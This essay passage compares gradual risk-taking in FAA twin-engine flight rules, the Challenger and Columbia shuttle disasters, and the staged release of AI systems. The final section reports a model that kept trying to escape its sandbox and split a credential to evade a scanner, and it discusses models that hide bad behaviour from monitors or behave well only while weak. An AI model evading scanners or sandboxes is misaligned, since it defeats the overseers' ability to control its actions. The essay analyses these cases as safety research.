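Each extension applied only to airlines and aircraft that met certain requirements. An airline generally needed a year of experience with a particular airplane-engine combination before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180. The FAA also measured how often the engines shut down in flight. Its *Appendix K*, which contains the current design standards, sets the maximum rates below. The last column is a simple estimate of the chance that the second engine also fails during the longest permitted diversion, assuming engines fail independently at exactly the maximum rate.

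| Permitted time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails during the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 4 in 100,000 |

If the FAA had extended the time from 120 to 180 minutes without a stricter limit on shutdowns, the chance would have risen from 10 to 15 in 100,000. Instead, the FAA let aircraft fly further from an airport only if their engines were reliable enough to reduce that chance, so this particular risk did not grow even though the margin in minutes shrank.

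Engines improved as the program expanded. The number of these extended flights worldwide rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before the program began, the FAA thought the best rate the industry could achieve was 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and maintenance, and says the program's requirements contributed greatly. But it was describing its own program, and engines might have improved somewhat without it.

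The independence assumption leaves out causes that stop both engines at once. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power because it had been given too little fuel, and in 2001 another did so after a fuel leak that its crew had not noticed. The FAA said "we were extremely lucky" in both cases, and used them to justify a new low-fuel alert that must sound while the aircraft can still reach an airport. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people tended to treat near misses as successes, but the FAA treated these two as warnings.

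A shutdown rate can also mislead when a fleet is small. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so a single shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the strictest limit. For this reason the FAA does not withdraw an airline's approval over the rate alone. Airlines must investigate each shutdown and report how they are working to prevent another. If the FAA finds a common cause or a fault in an airline's program, it can shorten the permitted time or withdraw approval until the airline fixes the problem.

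Many operators and manufacturers of airplanes with three or four engines also argued from past success when they opposed new FAA rules for long flights, saying that 35 years of experience showed the rules were unnecessary. The FAA did not accept this record as proof that flights under newer conditions would be safe. It replied that most of the earlier flights had stayed near suitable airports, while newer routes crossed more remote areas and some of the old diversion airports had closed. It still dropped some requirements that it could not justify on cost.

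With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve a new aircraft for extended flights without service experience. The manufacturer must show that it has corrected the relevant faults of earlier aircraft and must pass demanding ground and flight tests. The airliner case therefore depends partly on learning in small steps and partly on being able to test engines on a bench.

### Six conditions

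Small steps can be a sound way to learn or a way to drift toward an accident. Six conditions help tell the two apart. The airliner program met most of them fairly well.

1. The organization writes down the expected result and the stopping point before it takes the step. The FAA set its maximum shutdown rates in advance, whereas NASA's test of whether damage fell within past experience grew looser with each worse flight. A written prediction is useful only if a wrong one stops the program. The shuttle kept flying after an O-ring lost nearly twice as much material as Thiokol had calculated was possible.

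2. People can trace the effects to one change. NASA could not, because it altered several things about its boosters at once. Airlines also changed many things together, but the requirement to investigate each shutdown made it easier to find the cause.

3. The organization measures the danger itself. Engine shutdowns are much more common than crashes and are directly related to the danger of flying far from an airport. A count of aircraft that landed safely would have taken far longer to reveal a problem. Safe optimization likewise needs a score that falls as the limit approaches, and it fails if the score stays high until a cliff.

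4. Harm shows promptly, or the organization waits long enough for it to show. Crews know at once when an engine stops. Where harm takes five years to appear, a successful year is weak evidence, and the next step should wait.

5. The organization can undo the step. The FAA can return an airline to shorter distances after a run of shutdowns. Greenhouse gases already in the air are much harder to remove. Being able to undo the step does not mean being able to undo an accident, so this condition is useful only if a warning comes first.

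6. Those who would bear the loss have a say in the decision. Otherwise the organization is likely to choose a riskier stopping point than they would. The group that drafted the FAA's 2007 rule included pilots' unions and groups that support the families of accident victims, alongside airlines and manufacturers. Having a seat in the group did not give them control over the outcome, but they could object before the aircraft flew any further from an airport.

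## Experiment or culture: two readings of the Challenger launches

Starbuck and Milliken treat the shuttle flights as reasonable experiments that went on until one crossed an unseen limit. Vaughan thinks people at NASA had come to see a damaged joint as normal. Both accounts reject what many people believed in 1986, that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to protect the schedule.

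### The charge of knowing wrongdoing

Regulators and scholars often picture managers who break safety rules as "amoral calculators" who weigh the gain from a violation against the likely penalty. Vaughan's 1998 article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes how well the Challenger story seemed to fit this picture. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so it depended on fees for launching commercial satellites, and more flights meant more fees. On this view, NASA's managers overrode the engineers and broke the rules about passing safety concerns upward because a delay would cost money.

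The Commission itself wrote of "flawed decision making", a milder charge. But its report contained plenty of material to support the harsher one, as Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster*. It described pressure to launch on time, reprinted old memos in which engineers warned about the joint, and told how a manager had waived a launch constraint flight after flight. NASA had not told the Commission about the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and the hearings, polite at first, became hostile once the members learned of it.

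Vaughan at first believed that NASA had committed misconduct. In 1986 she was writing a book that compared corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she wanted a case of misconduct by an organization that did not seek profit. Thirteen months into the work, she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three actions had complied. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the history of decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified in public.

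Vaughan found that outsiders had misread much of NASA's language. Members of the Commission asked why anyone would "waive" a launch constraint, as though Mulloy had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review, and the agency's rules supported Mulloy's view that a launch constraint only required that review. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts. She also found a 1981 NASA document that explained them. Every part carried some risk that engineers could not remove, and before each launch they had to state whether that risk was acceptable.

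These findings show that managers acted openly and followed the rules, but not that the rules were good. If every part is labeled "acceptable risk", readers cannot use the label to identify which part has a problem.

Some of Vaughan's corrections are weaker. She objects that the Commission reported Ray's 1977 memo as calling the design unacceptable, when he had written that making no change was unacceptable and had listed changes that would help. The difference is small, because rejecting "no change" also means rejecting the existing design. She also argues that Boisjoly's 1985 warning of a catastrophe did not sound alarming inside the program, because he was using an official NASA term for the effect of a failure, and it applied to more than 700 parts. But Boisjoly had also called it a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold, which described how likely a failure was, while NASA's categories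 covered only how bad it would be.

Her better evidence is that NASA often delayed launches. It had put off Challenger's last flight three times and the flight before it seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have had little reason to gamble, since losing a shuttle would stop the program for longer than any wait for better weather. Knowing wrongdoing would mean that a manager believed the danger was serious and launched anyway. NASA management's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 was badly wrong, but a manager who believed it was not knowingly gambling.

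Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but thinks it overstates the case that no one knowingly did wrong. Vaughan often argues this by showing that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven", since people can also follow rules to cover a choice they know is wrong. He adds that she had limited access to events at Thiokol. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching without firm data, a very unusual step for a contractor. Meiksins thinks this suggests they may have been more worried beforehand than the documents indicate. The evidence against knowing wrongdoing is therefore good for the managers at Marshall but less complete for those at Thiokol.

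### A standard that moved with each decision

Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters dealt with joint damage in the same five steps, launch after launch:

1. An inspection after a flight revealed a sign of danger, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. The group officially acknowledged that the risk had risen.
3. Its engineers reviewed the evidence with tests and calculations.
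4. The group officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

When the shuttle came back safely, the decision to accept damage became a precedent. The next review compared new damage with what the last one had accepted, rather than with the original design. Suppose each review accepts damage up to 10 percent worse than the one before. After ten reviews, the group could accept damage 2.6 times as bad as at the start, and after 24 reviews nearly ten times as bad, without any single review making a bold decision. Vaughan calls NASA's version of this "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

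The order of the evidence was also misleading. Because the shuttle was a new, reusable design, engineers expected to find something to repair after every flight. Most flights had no booster damage. When one did, engineers looked for a cause specific to that flight, fixed it, and then often saw several clean flights, which seemed to confirm the fix. But a useless fix would often have seemed to work too. From February 1984 on, field joints were damaged on about 40 percent of flights. At that rate, a useless fix would be followed by one clean flight 60 percent of the time and by two in a row 36 percent of the time.

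Vaughan found that managers and engineers had accepted the damage together, though she had expected managers to argue for the schedule and engineers for safety. The engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared the charts used to clear earlier ones. She explains the two groups' agreement by what she calls the culture of production, a set of beliefs about normal engineering work that people bring from their training and that NASA reinforced. Engineers learn to expect limited budgets, to trade cost against safety and to settle for designs that are good enough.

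Vaughan argues that groups at NASA faced three demands in this culture. They had to do rigorous numerical analysis, a tradition left by the Apollo moon program. They had to meet cost and schedule goals under later pressure from Congress and the White House. They also had to complete the large amounts of paperwork and follow the many procedures that came with the growing use of contractors. A group that met all three demands felt it had done everything safety required. The engineers knew that the boosters were working but not why they worked as they did, and concern about cost and schedule kept them from halting flights long enough to find out.

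The same concern determined which problems got attention. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on the parachutes that lowered the used boosters into the sea than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank, and replacing it was expensive. By comparison, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings".

Vaughan attributes the failure of anyone outside the group to step in to what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides up work and information keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is. She rejects the idea that managers hid the problem, since everyone knew about the damage. Readiness reviews began at the lowest level with thick packages of charts and arguments that lasted all day. By the top level, the booster presentation was down to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had dropped out. Senior officials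 could question only what the group presented. Outside safety panels did not visit often and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

### Rational choices within a culture

Vaughan agrees with the experiment reading more than the labels "experiment" and "culture" suggest. In her 1998 article, she writes that people's choices "tend to be rational within situational contexts", and she calls every launch recommendation a rational choice in that sense. Like Starbuck and Milliken, she thinks sensible people in the same position would probably have done the same.

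Theories of rational choice usually take people's goals, options and evidence as given and identify the option with the best consequences. Vaughan, by contrast, argues that people at NASA relied more on precedent than on predicted consequences. She also suggests that people's preferences can stay fixed while their options narrow. People at NASA could care about safety as much as before and no longer think that a reasonable engineer would propose grounding the shuttle to redesign the joint. The booster project's chief engineer told her that a redesign needed proof of an unsafe condition, and that he could not recall anyone at Marshall or Thiokol offering any.

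An organization that starts from a prior and a known loss from failure can often work out its stopping point before it takes the first step, but one that asks only whether the next step resembles the last has no stopping point, however carefully it works.

Culture also affects what people count as evidence. Suppose hot gas gets past a primary O-ring and the backup ring holds. People who treat the flight as a near miss should become more worried, while people who record it as another success should become slightly less so. People must decide what the evidence is before they can use Bayes' rule to update on it. In Starbuck and Milliken's view, people draw too much comfort from the record, whereas Vaughan thinks much of the problem arises earlier, when people decide how to record a flight.

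### The launch record and the six conditions

The six conditions for sound experimentation can help to show how far the shuttle flights deserved the name of experiments.

The organization should write down the expected result and the stopping point in advance. Thiokol calculated a maximum for O-ring damage, but NASA had no stopping point tied to it. If a launch constraint only required an extra review, as Vaughan's defense of Mulloy holds, then no amount of damage obliged anyone to stop. The main test was whether damage fell within past experience. Suppose ten flights return with damage that varies randomly, with no trend. The second flight has an even chance of being worse than the first, but the tenth has only a 1 in 10 chance of being the worst so far. On average the test flags about three of the ten flights, counting the first, and the flags become rarer even though the joint is no safer.

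In an experiment, people should also be able to trace effects to one change. Engineers believed they were doing this, because they found a cause for each incident. But they explained one flight at a time, and nobody plotted all the flights together to see what the damaged ones had in common.

The group came closer to measuring the danger by recording how deeply each O-ring had burned, which was far more informative than counting safe landings. But Challenger was lost because its O-rings failed to seal, and the depth of a burn is a poor guide to how fast a cold ring will seal. Thiokol's bench tests of how quickly cold rubber springs back came closer to measuring that danger, and the engineers brought them up on the eve of the launch.

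Engineers found damage promptly because they inspected the recovered boosters after each mission. NASA could also have reversed course at any time before the last launch by stopping flights or launching only in warm weather.

The last condition is that the people who would bear the loss have a say. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that Challenger's astronauts had heard the cold was not a problem. Nobody had described the danger to them, so they could not object to it.

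The conditions for rational experimentation that depended on the joint mostly held, because damage appeared quickly, engineers could measure it, and NASA could turn back, but those that depended on the organization mostly failed. This weakens the claim that Challenger crossed a limit nobody could have foreseen. Small steps could have worked if NASA had decided beforehand how much damage would make it stop.

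### What each reading explains

Vaughan explains the changing standards better than Starbuck and Milliken do. Success might well persuade a careful experimenter to tolerate more damage, but the experimenter would know how much the tolerance had grown. People at NASA judged damage against the most recent damage they had accepted, so they did not notice how far their standards had moved. Her account explains less about changes that NASA made on purpose, such as the lighter booster cases. Starbuck and Milliken explain those better, as the work of managers who see unused strength and want to use it.

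The waivers fit both readings. On Vaughan's reading, six waivers in a row alarmed nobody who signed them because each one completed a procedure. On Starbuck and Milliken's, the next waiver was easy to grant because the last flight had returned safely.

NASA did not tolerate every fault equally, however. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal balls in a strut assembly, because these faults could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle. If a run of successes made people tolerant in general, NASA should have tolerated these faults too. Success seems to have made it tolerant only where the meaning of the damage was unclear. The stoppages are also some evidence against the claim that only a serious failure interrupts the shrinking of margins, though in these cases NASA was repairing faults and had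 not been cutting a margin on purpose.

If the culture shaped everyone's view of the joint, it is harder for Vaughan to explain why Thiokol's engineers suddenly recommended against flying on the eve of the launch. She answers that the forecast temperature was outside all experience and that the engineers argued against the launch in the culture's own terms. They set a deadline so that NASA could decide before costly preparations began at midnight. In their hurry they divided up the charts and sent them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors. After Thiokol's private discussion, people at Marshall and Kennedy did not know that its engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there had been expecting a cancellation. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage but no disaster, and the one who feared a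 disaster had said nothing on the call.

When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly contested her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint seems partly justified, because he had been pressing for a fix for months. Starbuck and Milliken can explain his objection, since they expect engineers to want more margin than managers do. But they would also expect engineers to have objected all along, and the engineers had recommended flying for years. Vaughan better explains those years of agreement, but Starbuck and Milliken better explain the split on the night before the launch.

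NASA's managers also asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, which a rational experimenter would not have done. Suppose a delay was one-hundredth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point, even if nobody could show that the joint would fail. Twenty-four successful flights help to explain why the managers took flying as the default. Vaughan's account can explain why they wanted proof in numbers. Anyone making a case in a NASA review had always needed numbers, and because the joint was officially acceptable, the engineers now had to make the case against it. She thinks that strict numerical standards suit a decision to fly, but that when conditions are new and engineers want to wait, managers should accept the judgment of those who know the hardware best.

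### Columbia as a test

Starbuck and Milliken expect a disaster to interrupt fine-tuning, and Challenger did so for the booster joint. But the loss of foam from the external tank had begun with the first flight in 1981, and it continued after Challenger. At one spot on the tank, the left bipod ramp, foam came off on about 10 percent of the flights for which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had visible evidence. The two histories match closely:

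| | O-rings before Challenger | Foam before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | No erosion expected | No damaging foam strikes expected |
| Late warning | January 1985: gas gets past two primary rings after cold nights on the pad | October 2002: a large piece of foam damages part of a booster |
| Response | Engineers think such cold is unlikely to return, and better temperature tests wait | Managers postpone the deadline for a fix until after the next flight, then until after Columbia's |
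| What engineers asked for | No launch below 53°F | Pictures of the shuttle's wing in orbit |
| What managers asked for | Numbers to show the danger | Proof of a "mandatory need" for pictures |

The foam struck Columbia 81.9 seconds into its flight, and engineers at several NASA centers began studying the strike without waiting for orders. Managers asked for evidence that only pictures could have provided. Meanwhile, engineers relied on a computer model to analyze an impact 400 times outside the model's validated range. The Board compared past experience at NASA to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger departure from the design.

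NASA's handling of foam strikes looks more like Vaughan's account than Starbuck and Milliken's. Their theory could still hold if it applies to each part separately, because the joint had failed and the foam had not. But then an organization learns from a disaster only about the part that failed and keeps judging the others as it did before. Foam strikes also don't fit fine-tuning well, since nobody was adjusting a working system to get more out of it. NASA had expected and budgeted from the beginning to replace damaged heat-resistant tiles after flights, so it treated foam strikes as a repair cost.

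Their mechanism does appear in Vaughan's account, in *System Effects*, of what happened to NASA's safety staff. After Challenger, NASA hired more safety personnel and set up a new safety office, though without the direct authority over safety that the Commission had wanted. After budget cuts, NASA reduced the staff again and relied more on contractors. Successful missions helped justify these cuts by reviving the belief that the shuttle had become a routine vehicle. Vaughan does not think success alone was responsible. The White House and Congress set the budget, the International Space Station brought a new schedule to meet, and success made it easier to give way to these pressures.

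The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's theory less than it first appears to. In 1996 she argued that the flawed system would produce another accident. But if the risk of each flight was constant at 1 in 100, another loss was more likely than not within 69 flights, whatever the culture. At that risk, the chance of flying the 87 missions between the accidents without a loss was 42 percent. The second accident alone therefore does not show that margins had been shrinking, and the case that they had depends on the documents about foam.

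The Board is not an independent source either, because Vaughan worked on its staff as a researcher and writer and lists the chapter comparing the two accidents as her own work. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, gave some separate support when she remarked on "echoes" of Challenger. The chapter also cites Starbuck and Milliken's article on fine-tuning.

The Board also follows Vaughan in rejecting Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, arguing that its players know they may be about to die. This objection doesn't address Feynman's other criticism, that people lowered their standards because they had got away with it last time, which a person can do while feeling safe.

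Before Challenger, worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the joint, but the Board found no comparable series about foam before Columbia. In 2003, some NASA managers acted outside the rules, through what the Board calls an informal chain of command, while holding engineers strictly to procedure. So rule-following, which is central to Vaughan's explanation of Challenger, cannot fully explain Columbia.

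### Uncertainty that nobody could remove

The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch think critics of the launch expect too much of engineers. In *The Golem at Large*, they warn that blame for Challenger is harder to assign than it seems. An essay on The Society Pages summarizes their argument. NASA and Thiokol tested how wide the gap in the joint became at liftoff, but they disagreed about how to measure it. Each side thought its own method was more scientific, and further tests did not settle the disagreement. The O-rings were also just one of many parts that performed imperfectly. The engineers knew the amount of risk "could not be known for sure", and they looked at the evidence, applied their best standards and made a recommendation, as engineers usually do when they disagree.

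This supports Starbuck and Milliken's claim that no one knew where the limit was. It also raises a problem for Vaughan's account, because the behavior she attributes to a particular culture may be common wherever people work with new technology. If engineers disagree before most decisions, a manager has little reason to treat one more disagreement as a special warning.

But if nobody knows how wide the gap is, that is a reason to keep a larger margin. The uncertainty was also greater at 31°F than at 70°F, and plotting the undamaged flights alongside the damaged ones that evening could have removed some of it. Collins and Pinch explain well why nobody could calculate the risk, but they do less to explain why NASA treated the lack of a calculation as permission to fly.

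*Spacemen behaving badly*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees that the launch was a mistake, judging by the outcome, but finds it unclear what the participants should have done instead. It points out that engineers have always learned from collapses and wrecks, and it is true that NASA would never have flown the shuttle if it had grounded it for every fault. This is a fair objection to demanding that NASA remove all doubt, but a weaker one to waiting for warmer weather, an option that NASA had that night and that Thiokol had already recommended.

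### Real differences and differences of emphasis

Both readings hold that nobody knowingly did wrong and that each decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it. Starbuck and Milliken's "acclimatization" and Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" describe much the same thing, people getting used to damage that once surprised them. Starbuck and Milliken treat this as one influence among several, while Vaughan treats it as central, which is mostly a difference of emphasis.

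Starbuck and Milliken describe engineers and managers as two groups pulling in different directions, while Vaughan describes them as one profession with shared habits. They disagree about a matter of fact, and the charts from before 1986 favor Vaughan. However, Meiksins suggests that Thiokol may have held back its concerns because NASA was its customer, in which case some of the agreement in the documents was politeness.

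The two readings also differ on whether the people who ran the flights saw them as experiments. Starbuck and Milliken call the flights experiments because they were trials of an unproven system. According to Vaughan, NASA declared the shuttle operational after four flights, and schedule pressure encouraged people to treat it that way. Both descriptions can be true, and the combination is worse than either alone because the flights carried the risks of experiments while the people running them had less reason to take an experimenter's precautions.

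The two readings also suggest different remedies. If people are drawing the wrong conclusions from success, a written stopping point, a plot of all the flights and more bench tests should help. If culture determines how people interpret the evidence, people under pressure will reinterpret the stopping point too. Vaughan therefore wants safety offices with their own money and authority, goals that match budgets, and outside observers whom the organization replaces every year before they absorb its habits.

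Her remedy is harder to carry out than a stopping rule and harder to check, since outsiders can at least see whether people have kept a stopping rule. She concedes that the Board gave NASA only vague directions for changing its culture. In December 2003 NASA advertised for a contractor to make the change and at first allowed three weeks for proposals, which she saw as more of the deadline pressure the Board had criticized.

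The evidence from NASA favors Vaughan on whether such rules survive. The launch constraint was the closest thing to a stopping rule, and Mulloy waived it six times. Improvements made to fault tracking after Challenger also deteriorated as staff left. The FAA's limits on twin-engine airliners lasted much better. They were written, numerical rules, as the experiment reading would recommend, and the FAA did not have to sell tickets or keep a flight schedule.

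## Releasing AI systems in steps: the argument and its assumptions

AI companies release a series of increasingly capable models and study how people use each one while building the next. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. A model's capability corresponds to the load, and the limit is the capability at which the developer's safeguards fail. Nobody knows this limit in advance. NASA declared the shuttle operational after four flights, whereas OpenAI says it is still learning from each release.

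### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes the basic argument for releasing AI systems in steps. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI observes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so it would rather learn from weaker systems in real use than plan everything in advance. It wants to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which there is no chance to recover from a serious mistake. A gradual transition would also give governments time to write rules and workers time to adjust.

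OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* ties this argument to a view of how AI progresses. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap from toy problems to world-changing systems. In that case, developers would learn little about strong models from weak ones, and could practice only by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn from each model how to handle the next, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

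Gradual release could be useful even if nobody learned anything about the limit. People who have lived with weaker systems may be better prepared for stronger ones, so an accident would do less harm. That reduces the loss from crossing the limit, but not the chance of crossing it. Gradual release can reduce that chance only if lessons from the current system hold for the next one, and OpenAI calls such lessons "useful but not definitive". It says it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and that it might limit riskier models to trusted users. It doesn't specify how much harm would prompt either step, leaving its release criteria to a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

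Soon after the later statement came out, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that it tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Thiokol's engineers faced a similar standard the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that the motor would fail. OpenAI partly addresses this criticism in the statement by writing that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. But a company that thinks deployment improves safety will tend to see waiting as bad for safety, which makes it harder for anyone inside to argue for waiting.

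### The continuity assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind defend the underlying assumption in more detail and call it approximate continuity. They expect general capabilities to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If so, they can test their safeguards on each generation of models and prepare only for capabilities that could plausibly appear in the next few. They think they would very likely miss some major problem if a single step led from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

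Releasing AI systems in steps relies on the same smoothness assumption as safe optimization. Sui and colleagues' algorithm can test a new setting only because the user has stated how much the score can change over a given distance. Shah and colleagues need a similar bound on how much capability can change when a developer adds a given amount of computing power. They also accept the consequence of a loose bound: "The more unpredictable performance improvements are, the wider the required safety margins."

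Suppose a company decides that a model scoring 50 percent on a test of hacking skill would need stronger safeguards, and that its forecasts can be wrong by up to 20 points. It must then have those safeguards ready for any model forecast to score 30 percent or more. An error of that size is realistic. A study by Owen, cited by Shah and colleagues, found errors of up to 20 points when forecasting scores on broad tests for models trained with ten times more computing power.

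The evidence for continuous progress is stronger for broad ability than for single tasks. Shah and colleagues argue that when thousands of researchers work on many parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part rarely improves the whole by much. Searches of the historical record have found some large jumps in other technologies, but not many. OpenAI likewise describes computing power as the main driver of progress, with new algorithms discovered along the way. On individual tasks, scores have sometimes jumped, though usually by less than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent in one generation. Two of these were GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task that contest organizers had chosen because larger models gave odd results on it. Both models were trained with roughly ten times the computing power of the previous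 generation or more, so the developer had also taken a large step.

Some jumps come from the way people measure. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails unless the model gets every one right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Testers who record only completed attacks see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, while those who score each step see steady improvement and have much more warning. But Shah and colleagues admit that researchers often find the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them, and that the completed task is usually what matters for safety.

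Smooth growth in capability also does not guarantee smooth growth in danger. A ten-foot wall holds a prisoner who can jump a little higher each month until the month he can clear it. Guards who measure his jumps can anticipate this, provided he jumps as high as he can when they measure. Safe optimization needs a score that falls as the limit approaches, and a developer has such a score only if its tests reveal what the model can do.

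Release can help here, because users trying many things may find abilities that the developer missed. Shah and colleagues count this as a benefit of iterative deployment. They also point out that someone outside the company might discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable. Users would then have access to abilities that no one had tested for safety.

### The step that nobody can rehearse

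Some critics doubt that AI progress will be gradual enough to watch. According to Shah and colleagues, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that machines would hardly be useful until they were almost able to design better ones, so very good machines would appear with little notice. AI models have become useful well before that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems improve AI systems. Shah and colleagues agree that progress could speed up in calendar time, but they still expect no jump relative to research effort.

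Under their reply, the assumption still holds, but overseers have less time. Suppose AI researchers could do ten years of today's research in one. A harm that takes a year to appear would then show up only after models had advanced by ten years of today's research. Liski and Salanié's model of delayed catastrophes implies that taking several steps in quick succession without harm is weak evidence that any of them was safe. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to do much of the safety research too, so that safety research can keep pace.

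Another objection does not depend on speed. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people must make a dangerously capable AI safe on the first critical try, because a failure at that level would leave nobody to try again. A system that wanted to escape its overseers but was too weak to succeed might have reason to behave well, and it would lose that reason once it could defeat them. Releases before that point do not test how a system would behave after it.

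Suppose someone thinks a company's models are equally likely to be trustworthy or to only seem trustworthy while they are weak. If both kinds would behave perfectly at low capability, then by Bayes' rule the odds stay even after any number of clean releases at that level. Those releases would be no evidence of whether the models are trustworthy, whereas the shuttle's successful flights were at least weak evidence about its safety.

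The usual reply is that abilities and failures appear in partial form first. If untrustworthy models fail visibly in one release out of twenty, ten clean releases lower the probability that the models are untrustworthy from 50 to 37 percent, and one visible failure could show that they are. Shah and colleagues expect such failures because the harms that worry them most require a system to carry out complex plans reliably, and models rarely go from complete inability to reliability in one generation. A model between those two stages that attempted such a plan would probably fail and be noticed.

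OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this partial kind. The company gave a limited number of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but this one often kept trying to get past them. In one case, when a scanner blocked it from using a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions, the model split the credential in two so that the scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and restored limited access.

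This supports gradual release, because OpenAI found the problem when it could still reverse the release and few people were using the model. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's worry, because the model explained, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A system that hid its reasons would have been harder to catch.

Fixing such failures can also make later ones harder to see. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor may teach it to hide bad behavior instead of removing it. The shuttle's leak check had a similar drawback, since the air that tested the seal also blew holes in the putty protecting it. OpenAI reports that models that did better on its new tests also behaved more safely in use. That is the right comparison, but it covers only failures the company can detect.

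### When slowing down helps

Learning between steps takes time, and the current model may be dangerous while people learn. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, weighs the two in a group of papers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from keeping the current model in use, and it builds up with each month spent at the same level of capability. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it builds up with each unit of capability gained. Put together:

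danger in a month = (state hazard + step hazard × capability gained that month) × share of danger that safety research has not removed

Step hazard is like moving toward an unknown limit that gives no warning. Its total depends on how far capability rises, so going more slowly does not reduce it. State hazard is like the chance that a joint fails on a flight no harsher than earlier ones. Going more slowly increases it, because there is more time for something to go wrong.

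Suppose a lab plans to raise capability by one unit at a steady pace, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.5. The hazards sum to *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The last column assumes that each month of safety research removes 9.5 percent of the remaining danger.

| Time taken | Chance of catastrophe without safety research | Chance with safety research |
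|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 45% | 32% |
| 20 months | 50% | 26% |
| 40 months | 59% | 20% |

Slowing down is beneficial in the last column only because research makes the later, more dangerous stages safer. The simple stopping rule for an unknown limit did not account for this because it assumed a fixed limit, whereas safety research in effect moves the limit further away.

Gan applies the idea to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario covers the transition from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally and that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. He sets the productivity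 of safety research to match the group's judgment that a strict regime would cut the risk to 40 percent, which implies that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

A month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces future danger by more than the danger of using the current model for another month. At the start, the total hazard ahead is about 1.39, research removes it at a rate of 0.086 a month, and the current model adds only 0.002. The gain is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. By month 16 the gain is negative, because the current model is already very dangerous and little future danger remains for research to reduce. In Gan's model, it is therefore better to pause early when safety research is equally productive at every stage.

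The table compares several policies. Where safety research fails, Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk.

| What the lab does | Does safety research work? | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Develops at full speed | Either case | 75% |
| Pauses for a year at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research | Yes | 15% |
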